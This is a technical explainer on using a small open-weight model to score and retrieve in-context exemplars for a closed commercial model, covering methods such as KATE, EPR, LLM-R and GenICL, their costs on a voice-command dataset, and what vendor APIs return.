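# Using a small open-weight model to choose exemplars for a closed commercial model

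## Exemplars, open-weight models and closed models

A large language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, and how well it does depends a good deal on which examples it gets. Finding good ones takes many trial runs. When a vendor owns the large model and customers can reach it only through an API (a programming interface that takes in text and returns text), they can run the trials on a much smaller model that anyone may download. They then put the examples that work best there into the large model's prompt.

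A firm building a voice assistant might have 16,000 labelled commands, a closed model behind an API, and room for a few dozen of the commands in each prompt. *MTOP* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2020) provides public data of this kind, with 22,288 English commands on matters from alarms to recipes, about 16,000 of them for training. Crowdworkers wrote the commands, two annotators labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The labels are small trees rather than plain categories. For "call Zoey's wife", the outer layer is an intent to create a call. Its contact slot holds another intent, to look up a contact, which has slots for Zoey and for the relation "wife". The scheme has 117 types of intent and 78 types of slot. An instruction could describe the scheme at length, but a few labelled examples show it faster, including the brackets and capital letters.

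The limit of a few dozen exemplars used to be a hard one and is now mostly a matter of money. According to OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*, a single request to that model can hold up to 922,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, at $10 per million. If a labelled command takes 50 tokens, which is only a guess, all 16,000 would fit. Including them all would add $8 to the cost of every command the assistant handles, while including forty well-chosen ones would add two cents. The $8 would fall to 80 cents at the lower rate for text that OpenAI has already stored from an earlier request.

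### In-context learning and the candidate pool

In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and showed how well it could work with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights and typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead wrote out some completed examples, added an incomplete one, and let the model continue the text. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one completed example and 71.2% with as many as they allowed. They left open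 whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training.

An *exemplar* is a worked input-output pair in a prompt. Many papers use "demonstration" or "in-context example" for the same thing. Exemplars come from a *candidate pool* of labelled examples, here the firm's 16,000 commands.

GPT-3's first tests used exemplars drawn at random from the training data. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined how the random draw affected accuracy. They gave GPT-3 five random sets of exemplars for SST-2, a task of judging whether a snippet of film review is positive or negative. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, but the fifth gave 86.9% on the same test.

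They then asked whether closeness to the query was what made an exemplar good. For 100 factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, they built one prompt from the ten most similar training questions and another from the ten least similar. GPT-3 got 46% right with the near ones and 31% with the far ones. A hundred questions is a small sample, but the method they built on this result, KATE, held up on full test sets. KATE works as follows:

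1. A sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, encodes every input in the candidate pool.
2. When a query arrives, the encoder does the same for the query.
3. The program finds the pool inputs whose numbers lie nearest to the query's and puts them, with their answers, in front of the query.

With 64 exemplars per question, this raised GPT-3's score on Natural Questions from 28.6% with random exemplars to 41.6%. On a task of describing a table in a sentence, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 28.4 to 40.3. The choice of encoder also affected the results. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 59.2% with random exemplars, 57.5% with neighbours from a general-purpose encoder, and 62.4% with neighbours from the same encoder after further training on sentence comparison.

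Liu and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the firm's case. In the first, they left out GPT-3 and copied the answer of the nearest training question. This scored only 24% on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 was not just copying answers from the retrieved exemplars. In the second, they varied the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions. Accuracy rose with pool size when exemplars were retrieved but hardly changed when they were chosen at random. A pool of 16,000 commands is therefore little more useful than a small one unless exemplars are retrieved from it.

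The choice of exemplars matters even more for commands like the firm's. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) tested GPT-3 on 1,000 commands from MTOP and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label exactly. GPT-3 got 7.6% right with random exemplars and 52.5% with exemplars that a standard keyword search picked for the words they shared with the command.

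All of that concerns a model from 2020, but newer small models are still sensitive to the choice of exemplars. In *Meta-Sel* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B classified banking customers' questions with 83.9% accuracy using random exemplars and 92.3% using selected ones. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that changing the label of a single exemplar significantly altered accuracy for most of them.

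### Open-weight and closed models

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, use a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read the full set of probabilities it computes. "Open-weight" is not the same as "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example of the difference, because their licence terms are restrictive and Meta has not released their training code.

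With a *closed* model, the customer sends in text and gets text back, and the vendor doesn't have to disclose what happens in between. That may involve a hidden system prompt, filters, a web search, or more than one model. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the weights stay with the vendor. Researchers call this kind of access black-box.

What comes back through an API varies. Sometimes it is text and nothing else. Sometimes the text comes with *log-probabilities* for a few tokens. A log-probability, as Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains for its own API, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to a token. It is zero for a token the model was certain of and negative for anything else; a probability of one half gives about −0.69. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one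 conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities simply add up:

log p(answer | exemplars, query) = log p(token 1 | exemplars, query) + log p(token 2 | exemplars, query, token 1) + …

That sum is a sensitive measure of how much an exemplar helps. If an exemplar raises the probability of the correct label from 2% to 30%, the model may still write the wrong label with or without it, and the text alone would not show the improvement.

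The firm needs this sum for the *correct* label, which it supplies itself, rather than for whatever the model wrote. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines can compute it for any text. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered this for any text since the original GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1. Today OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes log-probabilities for the tokens a model has written and for up to 20 likely alternatives at each position, while Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty. Sampling the same prompt many times gives a rough estimate, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that this loses the efficiency of computing the number in one pass.

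### Selector, target and retriever

The *selector* is the small open-weight model used to score candidate exemplars and choose among them. The *target* is the model that receives the chosen exemplars and answers the query. Rubin and colleagues used GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, as the selector, and their targets included GPT-3, which is about 65 times larger. They scored each candidate by the probability GPT-Neo gave to the correct output when that candidate was in the prompt.

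Calculating this score requires the correct output, which isn't yet known when a customer speaks to the assistant. Most such systems therefore also have a *retriever*, a fast search component that finds exemplars for a new query and is sometimes trained on the selector's scores. KATE uses a sentence encoder as its retriever and has no selector. It chooses exemplars by how similar their inputs are to the query, without using any model's answers.

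One of Rubin and colleagues' examples shows why similarity to the query may not be enough. The query is "Remind me to add 2 dozen eggs to my grocery list", and the correct label treats everything after "remind me to" as a single piece of text, the task. The top choice of their retriever, trained on GPT-Neo's scores, was a command about getting two bottles of water, which doesn't mention a grocery list but has exactly the right label structure. The top choice of a rival retriever, trained to look for overlapping words in the labels, was a request to add a grocery list to the day's reminders. This request shares more words with the query, but its label has an extra slot for the date. The model produced the correct label with the first retriever's exemplars and an incorrect one with the rival's.

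The firm could skip the selector and score its exemplars on the target, though cost is one reason it may not want to. Rubin and colleagues scored 50 candidates for each training example, which for 16,000 commands means 800,000 runs of the model. At a guessed 100 tokens a run, that is 80 million tokens, or $640 at the $8 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, before any charge for output. Many firms could afford that once, but they would pay it again for each new task, each change to the labels and perhaps each new version of the target. A more thorough search that scored every command against every other would take 256 million runs and cost about $205,000. Testing exemplars in sets would take even more runs, since 50 candidates make more than two million sets of five. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025)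 treats the number of model calls as the main thing to reduce, and its search method needed 87% fewer of them than earlier methods without losing accuracy. With a small model on the firm's own hardware, the runs take time but cost little more than the electricity.

The other reason to use an open-weight model as the selector is that it gives access to full probabilities. This reason has grown stronger since 2021, when GPT-3's API still returned probabilities for text the customer supplied. A firm that pays for 800,000 runs of a text-only API can mark each answer right or wrong, whereas the selector gives a graded score for every run.

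People also choose exemplars for *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it has but does not display under a plain prompt. Good exemplars are one way to do this, but the resulting score is at best a lower bound on the ability, since another prompt might do better.

### Three questions to keep apart

When someone reports that a small model chose exemplars for a closed one and that it worked, the claim may be an answer to any of these questions:

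- Do the chosen exemplars help the target at all?
- Do they help as much as *native selection*, that is, exemplars chosen with the target's own scores or answers?
- Does the success reveal anything about the target, either how it works inside or how much it can do at its best?

Whether the selected exemplars help depends on what they are compared with. Nearly any set may look better than a prompt with no exemplars on the firm's commands, because any set shows the target the notation. Random exemplars are a fairer baseline, and nearest neighbours from an ordinary encoder are fairer still, because the firm could get those without running a selector.

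A gain over any of these baselines leaves open how much more native selection would have brought. A simple measure of that is the *share of gain retained*:

share of gain retained = (S − B) / (N − B)

Here B is the target's score with the baseline prompt, S its score with the selector's exemplars and N its score with native selection. Suppose the target labels 40% of commands correctly with random exemplars, 55% with the selector's and 65% with native selection. The share is then 15/25, or 60%. The firm would be right to use the selector's exemplars, but it couldn't correctly report that the small model chooses as well as the large one. It may also never find out what N is, because of the cost and access problems that led it to use a selector. It would still know that the selector's exemplars work better than random ones, which may be all it needs for a product.

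Even a share of 100% would not show that the two models work in similar ways, because the task alone could produce the same agreement. An exemplar whose label has the same structure as the query's would help a human annotator as well. A high share therefore doesn't justify treating the selector as a *surrogate*, an open model that people study in order to make claims about a closed one. The encoder that Liu and colleagues used on Natural Questions produces lists of numbers and writes no text, yet the exemplars it chose raised GPT-3's score by 13 points. That gain is not evidence that the encoder and GPT-3 are alike inside.

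Michaelov and colleagues argue that a good result from any closed model can serve as an existence proof that the system did the task at that level on that occasion. It cannot support claims about mechanism, because nobody outside the vendor can observe the internal states or tell whether the behaviour came from the language model or from something the vendor has wrapped around it. A good score also does not show the best the target can do. A small selector may give low scores to exemplars that only a larger model can use, and the firm would then never try them on the target.

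## How a small model scores and retrieves exemplars

Rubin and colleagues used their selector to score exemplars for training commands, whose labels are known, and then trained a retriever on the scores. They called the method EPR (efficient prompt retriever). Most later methods change only one part of it.

### Shortlisting with BM25

Suppose the training command is "call Zoey's wife". EPR first cuts the pool to 50 candidates with BM25, a formula that search engines have long used to rank documents by the words they share with a query:

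BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg) )

The sum runs over the words w in the query q. The count f(w, d) is how often w occurs in document d, |d| is the length of d in words, and avg is the average document length in the collection. The weight IDF(w) is larger when fewer documents contain w, so a rare word counts for more than "the". The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeating a word can add to the score, and b, usually 0.75, sets the penalty for long documents.

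EPR queries BM25 with only the label of the training command. Rubin and colleagues also tried the command with its label, but the label alone worked slightly better. Searching with the words "call Zoey's wife" would bring up commands about calls and wives. The label also contains tags for a contact lookup and a family relation, so it brings up commands with that structure.

### Scoring the fifty

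The selector now scores each candidate on its own:

s(e) = P(y | e, x)

Here x is the training command, y its correct label, e one candidate (a command with its label), and P the probability that the selector assigns to y given e and x. One pass over e, x and y gives the probabilities of the tokens of y, and s(e) is their product, so the selector doesn't have to generate any text.

Real labels run to dozens of tokens, but suppose this one had three: the intent to call, the contact lookup and the relation "wife". With made-up probabilities, three candidates might come out like this:

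| Candidate command | Call intent | Contact lookup | Relation | s(e) | log s(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone Omar's brother | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.360 | −1.02 |
| Text Priya's sister | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.200 | −1.61 |
| Call Zoey | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | −4.02 |

"Call Zoey" looks most like the query but comes last because its label has no lookup inside the contact slot. "Phone Omar's brother" comes first even though it shares no whole word with the query.

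EPR keeps the top five of the 50 scored candidates as positives and the bottom five as negatives, and drops the rest. The negatives are useful because BM25 picked them for sharing words with the label, so the retriever can't learn to reject them by their wording alone. The exact numbers have little effect on accuracy. With GPT-Neo as both selector and target, accuracy on MTOP was 63.0%, 64.2% and 64.1% with one, five and ten positives. Doubling the shortlist to 100 doubled the scoring work and gave 63.7%.

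### Training the retriever

The retriever consists of two encoders, E_X for commands and E_P for exemplars. Both start as copies of BERT-base, a small text encoder from 2018. The similarity of a command to an exemplar is the inner product of their two lists of numbers (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

sim(x, e) = E_X(x) · E_P(e)

Training adjusts both encoders to make a contrastive loss small. A loss of this kind is low when the positive is much more similar to the command than the negatives are:

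L = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻)) ) ]

In this formula, e⁺ is one of the positives, the eⱼ⁻ are negatives, and j runs from 1 to 2B − 1, where B is the number of commands in a training batch. One negative comes from the command's own bottom five. The others are one positive and one hard negative from each of the other B − 1 commands in the batch, which the encoder has already processed. Rubin and colleagues used batches of 120, which gives 239 negatives for each positive. Some of the negatives taken from other commands may be good exemplars for this command, since they haven't been scored for it.

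In the three-candidate example, let "Phone Omar's brother" be the positive and the other two be negatives. Suppose the untrained encoders give the positive a similarity of 2 and the negatives 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The positive's share is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, so the loss is −log 0.665, about 0.41. If training raises the positive's similarity to 3 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 0.17. With the original similarities, the loss would have been 2.41 if the positive had been the candidate with similarity 0.

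### Filling the prompt

For a new command, EPR searches much as KATE does, except that it encodes the pool with E_P and the command with E_X, then ranks the exemplars by inner product, largest first. It adds them to the prompt in that order until the prompt is full, leaving room for the command and the longest label it might need. It then reverses their order so that the best exemplar comes directly before the command. EPR does not use the selector at this stage.

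Scoring candidates with a language model improved results in one of Rubin and colleagues' comparisons, which trained the same encoders on the same 50 candidates and changed only the rule that sorted positives from negatives. With GPT-Neo answering, the MTOP score was 50.2% when the rule used BM25 scores, 57.0% when it used word overlap between labels, and 64.2% when it used GPT-Neo's own probabilities. EPR also beat a version of BM25 that searched with the test command's correct label, which reached 58.9%, so the selector picks up something that shared words miss.

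The small model's score is still only a rough guide. On BREAK, where the task is to split a question into steps, using the highest-scoring candidate as the only exemplar in the prompt led to a correct answer for 33.3% of questions, while at least one of the 50 candidates did so for 53.6%. Part of that gap is luck, because fifty tries will sometimes produce a right answer by accident.

### Plain text similarity

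Retrieval by similarity alone, as in KATE, needs no scoring runs or training. On MTOP with GPT-Neo, BM25 applied to the commands reached 52.9%, and an ordinary sentence encoder reached 48.7%. EPR scored 11 points higher than BM25.

EPR's lead over a sentence encoder depends on the task. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, compared methods on 30 datasets, with Meta's LLaMA-7B answering. Random exemplars averaged 57.9, a sentence encoder 62.1, and their reimplementation of EPR 63.5. EPR beat the encoder by 64.3 to 57.5 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only matched it on commonsense reasoning. An off-the-shelf encoder may be enough if the outputs are single words or facts that the model either knows or doesn't. The case for a trained selector is much stronger when the outputs are structured labels like those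 in MTOP.

### LLM-R: a reward model between selector and retriever

EPR throws away most of what the selector computes. In the example above, "Text Priya's sister" scored more than ten times as high as "Call Zoey", yet the loss treated both as equally wrong. Wang and colleagues built LLM-R to keep more of this information. It works as follows:

1. BM25 fetches 100 candidates for each training example. It searches with the input only, as it would have to for a new query, whereas EPR searches with the answer.
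2. LLaMA-7B ranks the candidates by the log-probability of the correct answer.
3. A reward model learns from the ranking. It is a small encoder that reads the query, the answer and a candidate together and returns one number, and it trains on a loss of the same form as EPR's.
4. The retriever learns to match the reward model's numbers, a process known as distillation.
5. The trained retriever fetches new candidates, and the cycle starts again.

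The loss in the fourth step has two parts:

L = α · L_cont + KL(p_reward ‖ p_retriever)

L_cont is a contrastive loss like EPR's, α is a constant (0.2 in the paper's experiments), and p_reward and p_retriever are the two models' scores for the candidates, converted to probabilities that sum to one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over candidates of p_reward · log(p_reward / p_retriever), which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

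With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the retriever's probabilities for the three candidates are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the reward model gives them 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The divergence between the two distributions is then about 0.06, and reducing it raises the similarity of "Text Priya's sister", which EPR's loss would have lowered.

When Wang and colleagues used the selector's log-probabilities directly as the distillation target, the average fell from 65.7 to 65.2. The log-probabilities made a poor target because they bunched tightly together for some training examples and spread widely for others. Without distillation, the average was 64.9. A second round of training raised the average to 66.5, and a third added nothing.

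The reward model therefore adds less than a point, slightly more than the noise in their runs. It makes sense for someone building one retriever for many tasks, as they did with a pool of 6.3 million examples. A firm with one task could start with EPR and lose little. Computing time doesn't rule out either option. Ranking candidates for 200,000 examples took them 12 hours on eight V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017. At that rate, the firm's 16,000 commands would take about an hour.

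### Cross-entropy difference and other scores at query time

Some methods do without a trained retriever and score candidates for each new query as it comes in. Iter, Pryzant and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Demonstration Selection with Cross Entropy Difference*, trained a separate small model on every candidate. They started from T-Few, which has 3 billion weights, and adjusted so few of them that each trained copy took only 2 megabytes to store. Their score for candidate i is:

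CED(i) = log P(y | x; θᵢ) − log P(y | x; θ_base)

θ_base stands for the weights before training and θᵢ for the weights after training on candidate i alone. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also contains y, the answer, which nobody has for a new query. In practice Iter and colleagues ranked the copies by perplexity on the query itself, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The candidate whose copy predicted the query best went into the prompt.

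The idea comes from theoretical work that treats an exemplar in a prompt as a small, temporary update to the weights. If that is right, an exemplar that would help as training data should also help in the prompt. The evidence from T-Few is modest. Iter and colleagues took 256 candidates from eight datasets and ranked them by how well T-Few answered with each. Their method's choice ranked about 16th on average, and the nearest neighbour about 20th. T-Few's average score was 0.50 with their exemplars, 0.49 with nearest neighbours and 0.46 with random ones.

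Each query must also pass through every trained copy, so the firm would have to train 16,000 copies and run all of them for each command. Grouping candidates into clusters and training one copy per cluster reduces this number. Iter and colleagues covered 2,048 candidates with 256 copies and lost little accuracy. They chose only one exemplar per prompt because many of their inputs came with long background documents. The method could be useful for a small pool of long exemplars, but a voice assistant has a large pool of short ones.

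A cheaper relative skips the fine-tuning. As *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets it out, the model computes how predictable the query is once the exemplars stand in front of it:

H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

An encoder first cuts the pool of exemplars to a shortlist. The small model then scores groups of exemplars from the shortlist using cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of a text. A group's score is the cross-entropy of the exemplars and query together minus that of the exemplars alone, and lower scores are better.

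A weakness of both approaches is that they measure how well an exemplar predicts the question rather than the answer. The exemplar "Call Zoey" would make "call Zoey's wife" very predictable but would still teach the wrong label. Rubin and colleagues tested an earlier method of this type, which picked exemplars by how probable they made the test command. It reached 18.1% on MTOP, against 52.9% for BM25, though it chose from only 200 random candidates and may have missed the good ones.

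### GenICL: learning from good and bad exemplars

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, start from the same score as EPR, the probability of the correct answer given one exemplar. What they change is the model that learns from it. Their method, GenICL, adds about 79 million trainable weights to LLaMA-7B. These weights represent z, a learned stand-in for a description of the task. Training alternates between two steps:

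- Given a query and a high-scoring exemplar, raise the probability of z; given a low-scoring exemplar, lower it.
- Given z and the query, raise the probability of the right answer and lower that of a wrong one.

This is preference learning, which developers more often use to train chatbots to give answers that people like. At query time, an encoder shortlists exemplars, the model computes P(z | e, x) for each exemplar e on the shortlist, and the eight with the highest probabilities go into the prompt.

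Removing the low-scoring exemplars from training lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 78.1% to 71.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that most candidates are useless for most queries, so a learner that sees only the few good ones has little to learn from.

With LLaMA-7B answering, GenICL scored 63.9% and LLM-R scored 57.5% on PAWS, a test of whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. They scored almost the same on sorting news stories by topic, at 92.6% and 92.4%. Random exemplars did better than both on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test. Zhang and colleagues credit their training objective for the gains, but the architecture may matter as much, since LLaMA-7B reads the query and the exemplar together, while EPR and LLM-R encode them separately and can only compare the encodings.

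Reading them together also makes GenICL slow, because each query requires one run of a 7-billion-weight model per shortlisted exemplar. The delay is tolerable for documents processed overnight, but someone waiting for a voice assistant to place a call would notice it.

### Influence scores

All the scores so far rate an exemplar for one particular query. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, instead looked for exemplars that help across a whole task. They drew random sets of exemplars, ran each set as a prompt on 200 validation questions, and recorded the accuracy. The influence of exemplar j is then

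I(j) = (average accuracy of the sets that contain j) − (average accuracy of the sets that don't)

If the prompts with an exemplar score 60% and 64%, and those without it score 55% and 57%, its influence is the difference between the two averages, 62 − 56, or 6 points. Each exemplar appeared in about thirty sets on average, so that the other exemplars alongside it varied. The exemplars with the highest influence then form one fixed prompt for every query.

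Nguyen and Wong ranked seven ways of choosing exemplars across nine tasks and a range of open models with 6 to 30 billion weights. Influence scores and a close variant had average ranks just under 3 (1 is best), compared with 4.37 for random choice and 4.33 for similarity to the validation questions. The advantage of influence scores mostly appears in prompts with about eight or more exemplars. Influence scores can also expose bad data. One exemplar with a clearly negative influence was wrongly labelled as using "tea" in different senses in "buy some tea" and "would you like some tea?"

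A fixed prompt qualifies for the vendor's lower rate on stored input because each of the firm's requests begins with the same text, while a prompt with new exemplars for every command mostly doesn't. But no fixed set of forty commands can show all 117 intents in MTOP. Influence scores suit tasks with a handful of labels, where the same exemplars help with nearly any query.

### Topic coverage

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, choose exemplars to fill gaps. Their method, TopicK, builds a list of topics from the pool, has GPT-4o mark the main topics of each exemplar, and trains a small network to predict topics from a text's encoding. An exemplar d then scores

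r(x, d) = Σ xₜ · dₜ / kₜ

for query x, summed over topics t. Here xₜ is how far the query needs topic t, dₜ is how far the exemplar covers it, and kₜ is how well the model already knows it, which they estimate from its accuracy on the pool without exemplars. The final score also includes ordinary similarity. After each choice, TopicK counts only what the next exemplar would *add* to the topics covered so far.

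In one example, the question asks what to call organisms that mainly eat plants, and the answer is "herbivore". The network rated the need for "carnivore", "omnivore" and "herbivore" at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87, and Llama-3.2-1B's knowledge of them at 0.72, 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing need by knowledge gives 1.26, 1.06 and 1.16. The retrieved exemplars followed these ratios from highest to lowest, with one on carnivores, then one on herbivores, then one on omnivores. Llama-3.2-1B predicted the correct answer better with each added exemplar, and its perplexity fell from 2.87 to 2.15, 1.63 and 1.37.

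TopicK doesn't run a language model at query time, and on one dataset it was 37 times faster than scoring candidates by conditional entropy. It also doesn't need log-probabilities, since kₜ comes from marking answers right or wrong. Kweon and colleagues didn't compare it with trained retrievers such as EPR, so their results don't show which performs better. The method suits exams and reference questions, where an answer draws on several pieces of knowledge. For the firm's commands, "topics" would have to mean intents and slots, which are already in the labels.

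### What each method would cost the firm

The counts below are rough figures for a pool of 16,000 commands. They leave out the small encoders and the target's own run.

| Method | Preparation | Language-model runs per new command |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 or sentence encoder | none | none |
| EPR | 800,000 short runs | none |
| LLM-R | 1.6 million short runs per round | none |
| Cross-entropy difference | 16,000 small fine-tunings | 16,000, or 256 with as many clusters |
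| GenICL | one short run per shortlisted pair, then fine-tuning | one per shortlisted exemplar |
| Influence scores | 60,000 long runs, with the pool cut to 400 | none |
| TopicK | 16,000 short runs and 16,000 calls to GPT-4o | none |

The figure for influence scores assumes forty exemplars per prompt. Scoring the full pool would take 2.4 million runs, each with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens.

Trained retrievers typically need retraining for each new task or target model, according to *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026). A firm that scores exemplars with an open-weight selector can postpone retraining when a new version of the closed model is released, because the release doesn't change the selector's scores. The firm would still have to test whether those scores suit the new version.

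### Scored one at a time, used together

EPR, LLM-R and GenICL all score each exemplar as if it were the only one in the prompt, but then include several. Suppose a customer says "remind me to call Zoey's wife" to an assistant whose labels spell out the call inside the reminder. A good prompt would include one exemplar with a reminder and one with a contact lookup. If reminders score highest individually, the prompt may include several reminders but no lookup. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work that found this problem in tasks whose answers combine several parts, where each exemplar was relevant but the set still lacked something the answer required.

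Wang and colleagues found that LLM-R tended to retrieve exemplars that were too much alike on SQuAD, a reading test in which many questions share the same passage. LLaMA-7B scored 64.1% with random exemplars. With LLM-R's exemplars, it scored 60.7% after one round of training the retriever, 57.3% after two and 52.5% after three, even though the retriever's average performance improved.

Nguyen and Wong's comparison supports the same conclusion. One of their seven methods tested each exemplar as the only one in the prompt, then combined the best. Its average rank was 4.24, hardly better than random choice. Influence scores, which rate an exemplar by how well it performs alongside different exemplars, did much better.

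The firm's task gives another reason to choose varied exemplars. When GPT-Neo labelled MTOP commands using EPR's exemplars, 84.5% of its labels repeated a structure from the prompt. Of these, 71.6% were right, compared with only 23.4% of the labels with a new structure. Including the right structure in the prompt therefore seems to matter a great deal, but a fifth copy of it probably adds little.

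Since testing every possible set would take far too many runs, a common shortcut is to choose greedily and subtract a penalty for repetition. *TraceICL* (2026), which deals with prompts that include images, does so with a rule called maximal marginal relevance:

MMR(d) = λ · score(d) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity of d to any exemplar already chosen)

The constant λ sets the balance between a candidate's score and its similarity to the exemplars already chosen. In this example, λ is 0.5, the prompt already contains "Phone Omar's brother", and the selector's probability serves as the score. "Ring Omar's brother" scores 0.35 but has a similarity of 0.95 to the first choice, so its combined value is −0.30. "Text Priya's sister" scores 0.20 and has a similarity of 0.40, so it goes into the prompt with a higher combined value of −0.10.

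More elaborate methods learn to pick the whole set. *MemComposer* (2026) lists several, including CEIL, which uses a probability model that favours sets whose members differ, and Se², which builds the set one exemplar at a time while keeping several partial sets as candidates. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reduces the compute needed to score sets by using the model's gradients to estimate how a set would perform, instead of running the model on each one. This requires access to the weights, so it can be done with the selector but not with a closed target.

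Choosing exemplars that complement each other gained little on the multiple-choice and sentence-pair tasks that Kweon and colleagues used. Removing the rule that counts only newly covered topics lowered TopicK's score by 1.0 to 1.8 points with Llama-3.2-1B. Adding CEIL's variety rule to a plain nearest-neighbour search raised the score by about one point on commonsense questions and 0.3 on medical ones. Nguyen and Wong also found that a simple sum of individual contributions predicted the accuracy of unseen sets fairly well, which would be unlikely if exemplars interacted strongly. But their tasks had short, fixed answers. Labels with several parts leave more room for one exemplar to supply what another lacks.

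Order seems to matter less once the exemplars are well chosen. Nguyen and Wong tested 100 exemplars in groups of four, in every order, and found that the last position had the most effect on OPT-6.7B's answers, which fits EPR's practice of placing the best exemplar there. But when Zhang and colleagues shuffled or reversed GenICL's choices, results on four datasets changed by at most 0.6 points. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) likewise found almost no change after shuffling eight well-chosen images.

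*You Only Edit Once* (2026) points out that a selector's scores are a proxy for whether the complete prompt produces correct answers. Its method starts with exemplars chosen by another selector, checks answers for correctness, and then either leaves the set unchanged or deletes or replaces one exemplar. The firm could do something similar with EPR's output. Because this takes far fewer runs than scoring the pool did, the firm could check answers with the closed model itself.

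## Choosing and testing exemplars through an API

How closely the firm can check exemplars on a closed model depends on what the vendor's API accepts and returns. The strongest models of late 2026 allow less of this checking than some older ones did.

### What the APIs return

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | adjustable only with reasoning off |
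| Claude Fable 5.2 | no | fixed |

The rows for OpenAI's models are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers can switch off reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, in Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to November 17.

A trial request is the surest way to find out what a model returns. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 for ordinary text but an empty list when asking for structured output, which forces the answer into a fixed format. That would affect the firm, because its labels are structured. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) obtained log-probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they found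 no log-probabilities for those models.

Log-probabilities for a few likely tokens are enough to score exemplars on a yes-or-no task. Chlenski and colleagues use the log-odds:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the target gives it a probability of 80% with one exemplar in the prompt and 90% with another, while "no" gets the rest. The target writes "yes" both times, but the log-odds are 1.39 and 2.20, so the second exemplar helped more. Calculating this score requires both tokens to be on the list that the API returns, and Chlenski and colleagues expect many missing values when answers are open-ended. The firm's labels are also dozens of tokens long. Once the target writes a wrong token, every later probability depends on that mistake, so the probabilities can no longer be combined into a score for the correct label.

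Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting for Fable 5.2, along with two related ones. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous version on Amazon's cloud, says temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. The firm therefore can't lower the temperature to get repeatable answers from these models, and a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence about the exemplars used to get it.

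A user could compare prompts by running each one many times through the API and counting the correct answers. About twenty runs of each prompt are usually enough to tell a success rate of 30% from one of 2%. To tell 4% from 2%, each prompt needs nearly 600 runs before the gap reaches two standard errors, or twice the typical size of a chance error.

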